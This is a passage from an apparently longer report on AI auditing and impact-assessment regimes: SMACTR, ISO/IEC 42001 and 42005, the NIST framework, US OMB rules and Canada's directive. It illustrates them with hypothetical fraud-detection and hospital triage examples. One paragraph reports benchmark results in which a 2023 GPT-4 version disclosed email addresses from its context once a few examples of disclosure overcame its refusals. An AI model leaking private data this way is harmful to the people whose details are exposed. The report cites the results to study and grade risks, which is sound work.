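Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure for a company's internal audit team to check a product against the company's own principles before launch. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. To illustrate it, they invented a consulting firm with two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take the picture when people smile.

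1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and confirms the principles it has to meet. The auditors study the intended use and similar products elsewhere, with little contact with the system itself. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. For the photo booth, the worst outcome they expect is excluded or dissatisfied customers. An ineffective screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.
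2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who worked on what, interview staff and review the history of the project. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique for listing how a product could fail and what would follow. This list determines what they test first.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors go through a checklist of the documents the team should have. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes how someone collected the data and what they contain. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that about 78% of the people in the photos are 45 or younger. If documents are missing, the auditors can make the team write them or write them themselves.
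4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. For the screening tool, they run a range of family profiles and look for associations with race or socioeconomic status. They rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. They collect all the documents in a design history file and summarise it in a report. The firm could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and make the feature opt-in. It might delay or cancel the screening tool.

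The procedure produces a good record of who decided what, although documents a team writes only because an auditor asked are weaker evidence than those written when the decisions were made. Both clients in the examples are invented, so the examples do not show how well the procedure works in a real company. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests, and warn that audits can become reputation management. They also leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit.

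SMACTR is mainly a pre-launch procedure. A team that used it on the fraud model could have found the doubled rate before any claimant was affected, if it had test data on both groups. The team would have to repeat the procedure to find a gap that appeared with an update a year later.

### Three methods from 2026

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) focuses on systems already in use and proposes treating auditing as a statistical problem. The auditor defines a constraint, such as a maximum gap between groups, and keeps estimating the risk that the system violates it. If the benefits agency allowed a gap of 2 points, the fraud model would exceed the limit, because the whole interval from 3.6 to 6.4 lies above 2. With a tenth of the data, the interval would include 2 and the agency would need more cases to decide.

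Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for sequential decisions that can control such errors.

Somebody still has to choose the constraint, and that choice can decide the result, as with the DWP and Amsterdam fairness tests. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica compared false positive rates and concluded that the tool was unfair to Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that it was fair by a different measure, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same for both groups.

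The fraud model could lead to the same argument. Suppose it also catches 380 fraudulent claimants in group A and 190 in group B. Half of its flags are then correct in each group, so it treats the groups equally by that measure, but it still flags honest people in group B at twice the rate of those in group A.

Vadlamani and colleagues also take six targets for audits of deployed systems from a NIST report: performance, the surrounding infrastructure, how people use the system, safety and security, compliance, and wider social effects. An internal team can usually examine all the technical parts, while outside researchers can often only try inputs and observe outputs. The paper is a proposal and does not report a trial of the whole approach.

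Züger, State and Winter developed the interview-based Impact-AI method with Greenpeace and another NGO, mainly for projects that promise social or environmental benefits (*Impact Matters!*, 2026). Auditors first study public information and technical documents and talk to independent experts. They then hold at least four interviews, two with an organisational lead and two with a technical lead, which together cover 68 topics and 218 questions. Finally, they analyse the answers and rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red.

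With the fraud model, they would ask why the agency needed AI at all, whether claimants had any part in the design, how much energy the system uses and what the agency plans to do after decommissioning it. A statistical test can't answer these questions. But most of the answers come from the people who run the project, and a technical lead who never calculated the flag rates by group could not report the gap. The method also does not check legal compliance. Züger and colleagues hope to add experiments on models and data where they get access. They had done two audits when they submitted the paper and plan to cover 15 projects.

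Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, starts from a catalogue of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) divides the catalogue into 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, and defines each subcategory so that one test procedure can cover it. According to the paper, a comprehensive audit usually covers about 10 to 30 subcategories (14% to 43% of the list). The paper also gives the usual scope as five to twelve categories, which can't be right because the taxonomy has only ten. Tags show whether auditors can best assess a risk in data preparation, in training, or in deployment and monitoring. Retirement has no separate tag.

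The auditor converts each measurement into a severity from 0 to 5, and the severities into a grade from A to E. Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate this with published benchmark results on whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from its context. The model revealed them in 0% of trials when it had no example of disclosure to copy, 51% after one example and 84% after three. These rates received severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the model got an E because the worst severity sets the grade. Averaging the rates to 45% would have hidden how easily a few examples overcame the model's refusals. Similarly, an auditor of the fraud model should base the grade on group B's 10% rather than the overall 6%.

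Grading by the worst result means a thorough audit can end in a lower grade than a quick one, because an auditor who runs more tests is more likely to find a bad result. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly correct for this by recording whether a problem is isolated or systemic. They have published only 32 of the 70 subcategories and keep most of the severity thresholds private, so outsiders can't reproduce most of the grades.

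### When to assess again

Suppose the 9,500 honest claimants all filed in one month, and an update in March raised group B's rate from 5% to 10%. The update would cause 95 extra needless checks a month. An agency that audits its model every January would discover the gap after ten months and about 950 such checks.

A schedule is still useful because it prompts a reassessment even if nobody has noticed a problem, and it can catch gradual changes in who claims benefits. Vought requires US agencies to include in each impact assessment a reassessment schedule and requirements for reassessment after significant modifications. If the agency had known about the update and reassessed the model when it arrived, it could have found the gap in March.

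Incidents and complaints are less reliable triggers for this kind of harm. An agency will notice if its system breaks down or leaks files, but 95 extra checks a month may not look like an incident. Claimants know about their own check but can't see the rate for their group. Some may not know a model was involved, and so have no reason to complain about it. Complaints become more useful if the agency counts them by group and decides in advance how many will trigger a review.

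The use of a system can change without any change to the software. The agency might start using the fraud score to decide which housing claims to process first. The code and the version number would stay the same, but the earlier tests would provide no evidence about the new use. The most dependable approach is probably to reassess the system after every important change to it or its use, and to audit it regularly to catch whatever the agency missed.

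### What counts as a modification

Vought defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A significant change in scope or purpose also counts.

The EU test for a "substantial modification" depends more on what the provider planned. It applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in use, as *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment, although general EU product guidance spares the provider from repeating tests on unaffected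 parts. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider. These rules will matter only once the high-risk duties begin. For regulated products, that is August 2028, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, eight months after the date for Annex III systems.

The two tests can give different answers. If a provider planned the retraining and kept within the limits it had set, the change is not substantial in the EU, but a US agency would still have to consider whether its old evaluation had become misleading.

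Supplier updates are among the hardest cases. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside its hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. He thinks the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated such an update, or whether an exception for systems that keep learning in use applies. He leaves the case open and wants the EU's AI Office to give guidance. He is also unsure about an employer that lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code or training data.

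Overall performance is a poor guide to whether an update matters. The March update would have raised the fraud model's overall false-flag rate only from 5% to 6%, and the model might have become more accurate on average. The agency can check an update before switching by running a fixed set of past claims through both versions and comparing the results by group. It needs notice of the update to do this. Schnurr finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications, so deployers would benefit from contracts that require notice and let them stay on the old version for a while.

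Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each raised group B's rate by half a percentage point would take it from 5% to 10%, and each could pass as routine. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he notes the extra burden. He is wary of a broad test because he thinks it would discourage companies from improving their systems. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow test. A simple precaution against drift is to compare every new version with the last audited version as well as the previous one.

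### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with their application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make the changes it lists without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. An earlier version, from December 2024, divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

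The manufacturer has to keep to the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change outside the plan, or one that misses its acceptance criteria, needs a new submission.

A benefits agency could write a similar plan for its fraud model. The plan might allow retraining every three months on the same kinds of data, as long as the new version flags no more than 6% of honest claimants in either group on a fixed set of test claims. The March update would fail because it flags 10% of group B, and the old version would stay in use. But the same update would pass if the plan applied the 6% limit only to honest claimants overall. Whoever approves such a plan therefore has to examine the acceptance criteria at least as closely as the list of changes.

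Schnurr notes that EU providers can choose how widely to define their initial conformity assessment, which affects how much reassessment they and their customers face later. A broad plan reduces that later work, but the reviewer has to judge changes that nobody has built yet. The plan can't describe how a supplier's next model will behave, but it can specify the tests that the model must pass.

Even a change that follows its plan can cause problems in another system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another on the ward that sets its alarm thresholds according to that estimate. The provider of the surgical system recalibrates it under a plan declared beforehand, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system may now give worse warnings, because its developers validated it with the old estimates.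 Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so the law may not require anyone to test the two together.

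## The case for self-assessment under management standards

In the hospital example, the companies that make the surgical risk system and the ward alarms may not know that their products exchange data. The hospital knows because its own staff connected them. It also has the alarm logs and the nurses who noticed the late warnings, and it can disconnect the two systems the same afternoon. An outside inspector would first have to learn that the connection exists. This is the main argument for leaving assessment to the organisation that builds or runs a system.

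Self-assessment can also happen monthly, which is more often than any outside auditor visits. In the benefits example, staff who compared the flag rates every month would have found the March update after about 95 needless checks, whereas a yearly audit would have caught it after about 950.

Supporters can also point out that legislation is slower. ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, published a management standard for AI in December 2023, four years before the EU's duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III begin. A management standard also goes out of date more slowly than a technical rule, because it contains little about any particular technology and instead commits the organisation to looking for its own risks whenever something changes, as well as at the outset.

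Bank supervisors already rely heavily on internal control. In 2026 the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions, fraud detection and other business. It covers performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit with independent challenge, which banks mainly carry out themselves. (The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term but left legal definitions unchanged for now.) But bank examiners have legal powers over banks, while a company that voluntarily adopts an ISO standard answers mostly to its customers.

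### ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard

The standard that ISO (2023) published is ISO/IEC 42001. Organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI can adopt it. It shares its structure and much of its wording with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing procedures. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

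| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Establish its role for its AI systems, who has an interest in them, and what the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks, plan impact assessments and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and controlled documents |
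| 8. Operation | Carry out the risk work and impact assessments planned under clause 6 |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review them |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

Clause 6 matters most for the people a system affects. The organisation first writes down its risk criteria, which define the risks it will accept. It then identifies the risks of its systems and estimates their likelihood and their consequences for itself, individuals and society. If a risk is too high, the organisation chooses controls, which are measures that change the risk, such as a test before every release or a second reviewer.

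Next, the organisation compares the controls it has chosen with Annex A, a reference list, to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. Mohandas, writing for the network Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls in the annex under nine objectives. The online summary *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)* lists the nine subjects as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, lifecycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It records its selection in a "statement of applicability" and has to justify what it includes and leaves out. A company that only buys finished AI products could, for instance, exclude some controls on development.

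Finally, designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risks. This leaves a record of who decided that the organisation could tolerate a known problem.

The impact assessment is a separate duty within clause 6. The organisation needs a process for assessing how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. A risk assessment alone could miss some of these effects because it also serves the organisation's own objectives. For example, a lender that wrongly refuses a few hundred creditworthy applicants may hardly notice the lost business, but each applicant has to find the money elsewhere.

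Clause 9 provides the continuous control. An internal auditor checks whether the organisation meets the standard and follows its own rules. The auditor can be an employee or an outside firm working on the organisation's behalf, but should not audit their own work. Suppose the benefits agency has a rule that staff compare flag rates by group every month, and an internal auditor finds that nobody did so in April or May. This is a "nonconformity", and the agency has to run the missing comparisons, find out why staff skipped them, perhaps because the only analyst was on leave, and prevent a repeat. In the management review, top managers go through the audit results and other evidence on how the system is working, and decide what to change.

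### ISO/IEC 42005, guidance on impact assessments

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but contains little on how to write one. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, provides guidance on this. The guidance is optional, so a company can meet the requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 by another method, such as a questionnaire like Canada's.

ISO (2025) recommends assessments throughout the lifecycle, from design to monitoring after release. The final draft, which ISO circulated in January 2025, suggests reassessment when there is a change in the system's intended use, users, data, performance or operating environment, in the applicable law, or even in customer expectations. The organisation should do the new assessment before it makes the change.

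The draft also lets an organisation reserve full assessments for "high-risk" systems and use a shorter form to identify them. The organisation should document what it means by high-risk. The self-classification problem therefore appears here too, but in this case the term has no legal definition.

For the assessment itself, the published standard that ISO (2025) issued has headings for:

- the system's purpose, with its intended and unintended uses
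- the data and their quality
- the algorithms and models
- the place of deployment, including the languages people speak there
- the people directly affected and other interested parties
- benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
- measures to address them

One annex of ISO/IEC 42005 contains a template, and another sorts harms and benefits by subject. *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), a summary by the British standards body BSI, lists fairness, reliability, safety and privacy among the subjects.

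The draft is weaker on who takes part. The possible contributors it lists include labour representatives and those responsible for research, sales, security and legal matters. Patients or benefit claimants are covered only as "other relevant interested parties". An organisation that follows the guidance has to consider them but doesn't have to speak to any of them.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certification cycle

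An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without telling anyone. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body, which sends auditors. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, can check the certification body. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

Some of these rules concern independence. A certification body cannot advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also cannot carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource the certification work. But the client still chooses and pays the certification body.

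Other rules require each auditor to have at least four years of full-time practical experience in IT or data protection, but only one year related to AI. Each also needs 24 hours of training and some experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and sector, and be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

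Before the audit, the client reports any information that it can't show the auditors, which may include source code and raw data. The certification body then judges whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access.

The first audit has two stages. The auditors first look mainly at the organisation's documents and readiness, then examine whether it does what the documents describe. The online summary of ISO/IEC 42001 describes a three-year cycle with annual surveillance, so the organisation gets shorter visits between full audits. A certification body can also make special visits, and can suspend a certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

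ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), from a UK certification body, advises that the scope statement name the organisation's role, its activities and the boundaries of its AI use, and refer to the statement of applicability. A company can limit its management system to one division, in which case "top management" in the standard means the people who run that division. The certification logo on the company's website then doesn't apply to the products of its other divisions.

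### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the American counterpart. It is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. The framework describes outcomes that an organisation should reach, sorted into four functions, and leaves the method open. These are examples, in the wording that NIST used when it compared the framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, slightly shortened:

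- Govern applies to the whole organisation and to every stage. Under outcome 1.7, it has procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, in a way that does not increase risks.
- Map establishes the context. Under outcome 5.1, the organisation identifies how likely and how large each impact is, using evidence such as past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.
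- Measure covers testing and tracking. Under outcome 2.11, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.
- Manage covers the response. Under outcome 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead.

Outcome 1.3 under the framework's Measure heading involves people beyond the project team: internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. The organisation also consults affected communities "as necessary", but its own tolerance for risk determines when that is.

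A user can keep one set of records for both the NIST and ISO documents, because NIST has mapped them to each other. NIST's comparison lists the matching ISO clauses and controls for each outcome, and another NIST table does the same for a draft of ISO/IEC 42005. This second table, for example, pairs the outcomes on accountability with ISO's guidance on responsibilities and approval.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One group of Govern outcomes covers diversity and inclusion in the workforce, so it will presumably be changed or removed. It is less clear what will happen to outcome 2.11, because the instruction does not mention fairness and bias as such. The project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists no draft of a new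 version, though NIST published a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Organisations still work with the 2023 text, which slightly weakens the argument that standards keep up better than laws.

### How widely organisations use them

Reliable adoption figures are hard to find. ISO and NIST describe their documents but don't count the users. NIST has a page of examples from organisations that use its framework, but nobody has to report adoption, because it is voluntary and doesn't lead to a certificate. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to count. Company announcements are a poor substitute for a count, because companies seldom announce that they failed an audit or gave up halfway.

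There are indirect signs that certification is young. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) refers to "a new certification market". ISO/IEC 42006 normally requires an audit team leader to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until 2027 it accepts three information security audits instead, which suggests that experienced AI auditors are scarce. In Europe, a catalogue entry from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) shows that ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, though this alone does not make it a "harmonised" standard that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act.

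### A hospital triage tool

A hypothetical hospital wants to buy an AI tool for its emergency department. The tool uses a patient's vital signs and a short description of the symptoms to suggest how urgent the case is, and a nurse makes the decision. The hospital runs a management system under ISO/IEC 42001, and its own rules require staff to assess every new clinical AI system before buying it.

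The team uses the template from ISO/IEC 42005. When describing the languages spoken in the area, the team notes that a fifth of the patients need an interpreter. The vendor's test report mentions only patients who spoke English. Following NIST's Map outcomes, the team also reads incident reports from other hospitals and finds one about a patient whose interpreted description was too short for the tool.

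So the hospital tests the tool on the records of 4,000 past patients who turned out to need urgent care. It already knows that nurses working alone rated 5% of such patients too low, whatever language they spoke. The numbers of patients rated too low, assuming that nurses follow the tool's suggestions, are:

| Patients | Nurses alone | Tool for everyone | Tool for English speakers only |
|---|---|---|---|
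| 3,200 English speakers | 160 (5%) | 96 (3%) | 96 (3%) |
| 800 patients with interpreters | 40 (5%) | 64 (8%) | 40 (5%) |
| All 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 160 (4%) | 136 (3.4%) |

The hospital's risk criteria allow an error rate of at most 5% in any language group. It therefore buys the tool but has nurses assess patients who need interpreters without using it. The medical director signs the risk acceptance for the remaining errors. This is the decision to proceed under outcome 1.1 of NIST's Manage function.

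In the autumn, an internal auditor finds that the night shift has been using the tool for all patients, including those who need an interpreter. Interpreters leave at ten, and a nurse with a full waiting room had typed in whatever a patient's relatives could explain. The hospital arranges telephone interpreters and changes the screen so that the tool stays off for these patients. An outside auditor who came once a year, in the daytime, could easily have missed the problem.

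When the vendor announces a new version, the team repeats the test before installing it. When the hospital stops using the tool years later, NIST's outcome on decommissioning applies. NIST's comparison matches that outcome only to ISO's control on operation and monitoring, so a hospital that relied on Annex A alone would have to remember on its own to plan for the tool's retirement.

### What a certificate does and does not establish

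Suppose that a second hospital tests the same tool and gets the same results, but its risk criteria apply the 5% limit to all patients together. The overall rate is 4%, so it uses the tool for everyone. Its managers discuss the 8% rate for patients with interpreters and accept it. Compared with nurses alone, the tool leads to 24 more mistakes among these 800 patients. Yet this hospital also set criteria, assessed the impacts, documented the results and obtained a signature. An auditor could question the choice, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no maximum error rate, and a certification body could certify both hospitals.

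The main objection to relying on management standards is that a certificate covers the organisation's processes and does not show that a given system is safe or fair. ISO accepts this limit, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The insurance that certification bodies must arrange likewise covers breaches of organisational obligations, which a note in the standard distinguishes from product liability.

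Auditors of management systems sample records, so in a hospital with 30 AI systems they may never open the file on the triage tool. The organisation also decides much of what they audit it against, including the risk criteria, the scope, and which requirements of interested parties the management system will address. A hospital could list patients as an interested party and then choose to address few of their requirements.

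Defenders reply that product tests are limited too, because each shows only how one version performed on one set of data. Amsterdam's welfare model passed such tests before its bias came back in live use. After a product test, patients depend on the organisation to keep testing and react to the results, which is what the auditors examine. No test of the tool would have revealed the night shift's mistake, because the tool was working as designed.

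Supporters of management standards can add that product certification and management system certification can be used together. ISO/IEC 42006 notes that a product certification scheme can use the management system certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. The product scheme would then set the error limits, and the management system would give some assurance that the organisation keeps meeting them.

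The reply is convincing about what happens after the launch, but less so about the 800 patients in the second hospital, whose managers followed the process and set a bad limit. A management standard can require an organisation to write down its limits and keep to them, but it can't ensure that the limits are good. Someone outside the organisation who knew the limit could at least object to it. ISO/IEC 42001 gives outsiders little help with this, because it requires the organisation to make its AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and the organisation decides what is appropriate.

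A buyer or patients' group that sees a certificate should therefore also ask for the scope statement, the statement of applicability, the risk criteria, and the triage tool's test results. The first two show whether the certificate covers the tool. The test results show how many patients the tool rates too low, and the risk criteria show how many such errors the hospital was prepared to accept.

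## The case for government-prescribed impact assessments

The second hospital chose a limit that left patients with interpreters worse off, and nobody outside had a chance to object before the hospital began using the tool. Governments that prescribe impact assessments try to prevent this by writing the questions themselves, so that an organisation can't avoid an awkward question by drawing up its own list. They also have a named official sign the answers, and some publish the result online.

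Supporters argue that the legislators and public auditors who already oversee government departments, and the regulators who oversee companies, seldom know enough about a particular model to ask good questions about it. If every department fills in the same form, a legislator can compare two fraud models without understanding how either works, and can ask the person who signed the form why a model went live. The form also helps staff, because an analyst who wants another month of testing can point to a rule, which is easier than telling a manager that the data look odd.

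Government-prescribed impact assessments require little new administration. In Canada, one office in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, advises departments and oversees compliance. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An inspectorate that examined every system in those institutions would need far more staff.

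### The seven parts of the US assessment

Under M-25-21, a US federal agency has to complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system, and update it periodically afterwards. Vought lists seven things the assessment must cover. The benefits agency from the earlier example, whose model flagged 5% of honest claimants in group A and 10% in group B, would have to write something like this:

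1. Purpose and expected benefit. The agency explains what the model is for and how it improves on the existing process. "Protecting public money" would not be enough without some analysis behind it. The number of frauds found per 100 checks, before and after, would be a good start.
2. Data. The agency summarises the data it used to build, test and run the model, describes how it collected and prepared them, and explains why they suit the purpose. If they include information about groups that federal anti-discrimination law protects, it has to describe that too. A reader can then tell whether the agency was able to compare groups A and B.
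3. Potential impacts. The agency documents possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, along with its plans to reduce any harm. It also considers the effects of not using AI, so it could argue here that the old random checks bothered honest people as well.
4. Reassessment. The agency sets dates for new assessments and specifies the tests that must follow a significant modification, such as the March update.
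5. Costs. The agency reports direct costs and any expected savings.
6. Independent review. Someone who was not involved in the development looks for concerns and gaps.
7. Risk acceptance. An official signs.

The fifth part can make a system look better than it is. Suppose each check costs the agency $50 in staff time and each fraud it catches saves $400. The model flagged 1,140 claimants, and half of the flags were correct, so the agency spends $57,000 on checks and saves $228,000, a net gain of $171,000. That figure leaves out the 570 honest people who had to wait for their money. They belong in the third part, where the agency can count them or say only that some delays may occur.

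In the sixth part, "independent" means only that the reviewer took no part in developing the system. The reviewer works in the same agency and could be a statistician from another office whose promotion depends on the same leadership. The reviewer can't block the launch, but the agency must include any comments in the assessment and show them to the official who accepts the risk.

An internal reviewer has advantages. A colleague can open the case files without a contract or a confidentiality agreement, and knows that a "short delay" in December can mean a missed rent payment. Written comments also have some force, because if the reviewer noted that group B's rate was double, the official who signed can't later plead ignorance. But this works only if someone outside the agency eventually sees the file, and Vought does not require agencies to publish it. They publish an inventory of their AI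 uses, along with summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact.

It also matters who signs. Vought wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the system's intended results. For the fraud model, this might be the head of the fraud programme, who can order a repair the same day but also has targets that the model helps to meet.

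### The other US safeguards and the ways around them

The assessment is one of several minimum practices for high-impact systems. Agencies must also test a system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. Once it is running, they must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or its context. They must also train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and, where practicable, include a fail-safe. In the benefits agency, for example, the software could release a payment automatically if no employee had looked at a flag within three days.

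People affected by an AI-enabled decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, which an agency can provide by extending an existing appeals procedure. The agency must also give users and the public a way to comment on the system, and take their comments into account. Vought suggests surveys, public hearings and sessions in which staff watch people use the system.

Several of these duties are conditional. Agencies must test and review systems in use only "where feasible", and offer appeals only "when appropriate". The list also contains no general duty to tell people that AI played a part in a decision. A claimant in group B whose payment is late may therefore not know to ask for a human review, even if they have a right to one.

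An agency can also use a system without meeting every requirement. The exemption for limited pilots requires that, when possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. This condition suits a chatbot better than a fraud-detection model, because the people the model is meant to detect would be the first to opt out.

For full deployments, the agency's Chief AI Officer can waive individual requirements on the grounds described earlier. The officer can't delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must reconsider it if the conditions of use change significantly. The officer can also revoke a waiver at any time. These controls make waivers traceable, but the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver and is also responsible for promoting AI there.

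If a high-impact system meets neither the minimum practices nor the terms of a waiver or pilot, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The benefits agency could keep its case-management software and switch off only the fraud score. If a system meets these requirements but performs badly, the agency needs a plan to suspend it until the problem is fixed, and must stop using it if proper mitigation is impossible.

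This rule is strong on paper, because a team that launches without an independent review has to get one, obtain a waiver or turn the model off. But the agency itself judges whether it complies, although OMB can ask for the documentation. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue simply because the agency had skipped its assessment. It also sets no fines. The later section on self-completed assessments covers whether agencies have complied.

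### What Canada requires at each level

Canadian departments complete their questionnaire at the start of design, when the impact level tells them which safeguards to build, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they ended up with. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat attaches duties to each level. In the 2023 version of its directive, the main ones were:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
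|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
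| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff complete them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, tell clients how to challenge a decision and publish information on how well the system works. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it. This addresses a common excuse that the vendor won't let anyone inspect the software.

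Approval moves up the hierarchy as a system's impact rises, the opposite of the American approach. A department's most senior civil servant (the deputy head) approves systems at Level III, and a committee of cabinet ministers (the Treasury Board) approves those at Level IV. A minister is less likely than a programme manager to understand the model, but also has less invested in it and has to answer for it in Parliament.

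In the earlier scoring example, one extra mitigation point moved a system from Level III to Level II. The table shows that this change would remove the requirements for the deputy head's approval, the training courses and a final decision by a human, while the number of peer reviewers would stay the same.

Peer review is the main protection against a wrong score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers check the questionnaire first. If an answer doesn't match the evidence, they should pause until the department has dealt with it, because the impact level determines everything else. They then examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model, though they need not reproduce its results. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

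The guide recommends experts from outside the department, which goes further than the American rule. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work, since each might go easy on the other. Reviewers have to disclose conflicts of interest, which may include payment for the review. Still, the department chooses the reviewer, pays any fee and can publish a plain-language summary in place of the full review. The department writes that summary in consultation with the reviewer, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell how rigorous the review was.

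Canada is also stricter about pilots. It treats a pilot as a system in production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, and exempts only research and tests that affect nobody. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot would probably have needed a published assessment there. A Canadian department that wants an exception from any requirement must get approval from two of its own senior officials and then take its case to a government-wide review board, whereas a US agency can decide such requests internally.

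Recruitment shows a similar difference. The Canadian questionnaire's instructions don't mention hiring, but the scope guide covers tools that screen résumés and filter candidates for interview. In the United States, the government's personnel office took a narrower view in August 2026. It told agencies that AI uses supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category that requires extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If an agency doesn't have to answer the common questions for these uses, the questions don't help its applicants.

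In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice to Level I and having departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system. Departments would also no longer be able to publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The government amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

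Penalties are the weakest part of the Canadian scheme. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure it considered appropriate and that public finance law allowed. The directive does not explicitly require departments to switch off a system that lacks an assessment, although a department that launches a system without publishing the assessment results is in breach. The scheme relies more on public scrutiny, since anyone can look up the published questionnaire, which asks for the name of the senior official responsible for the programme.

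### Korea's encouragement

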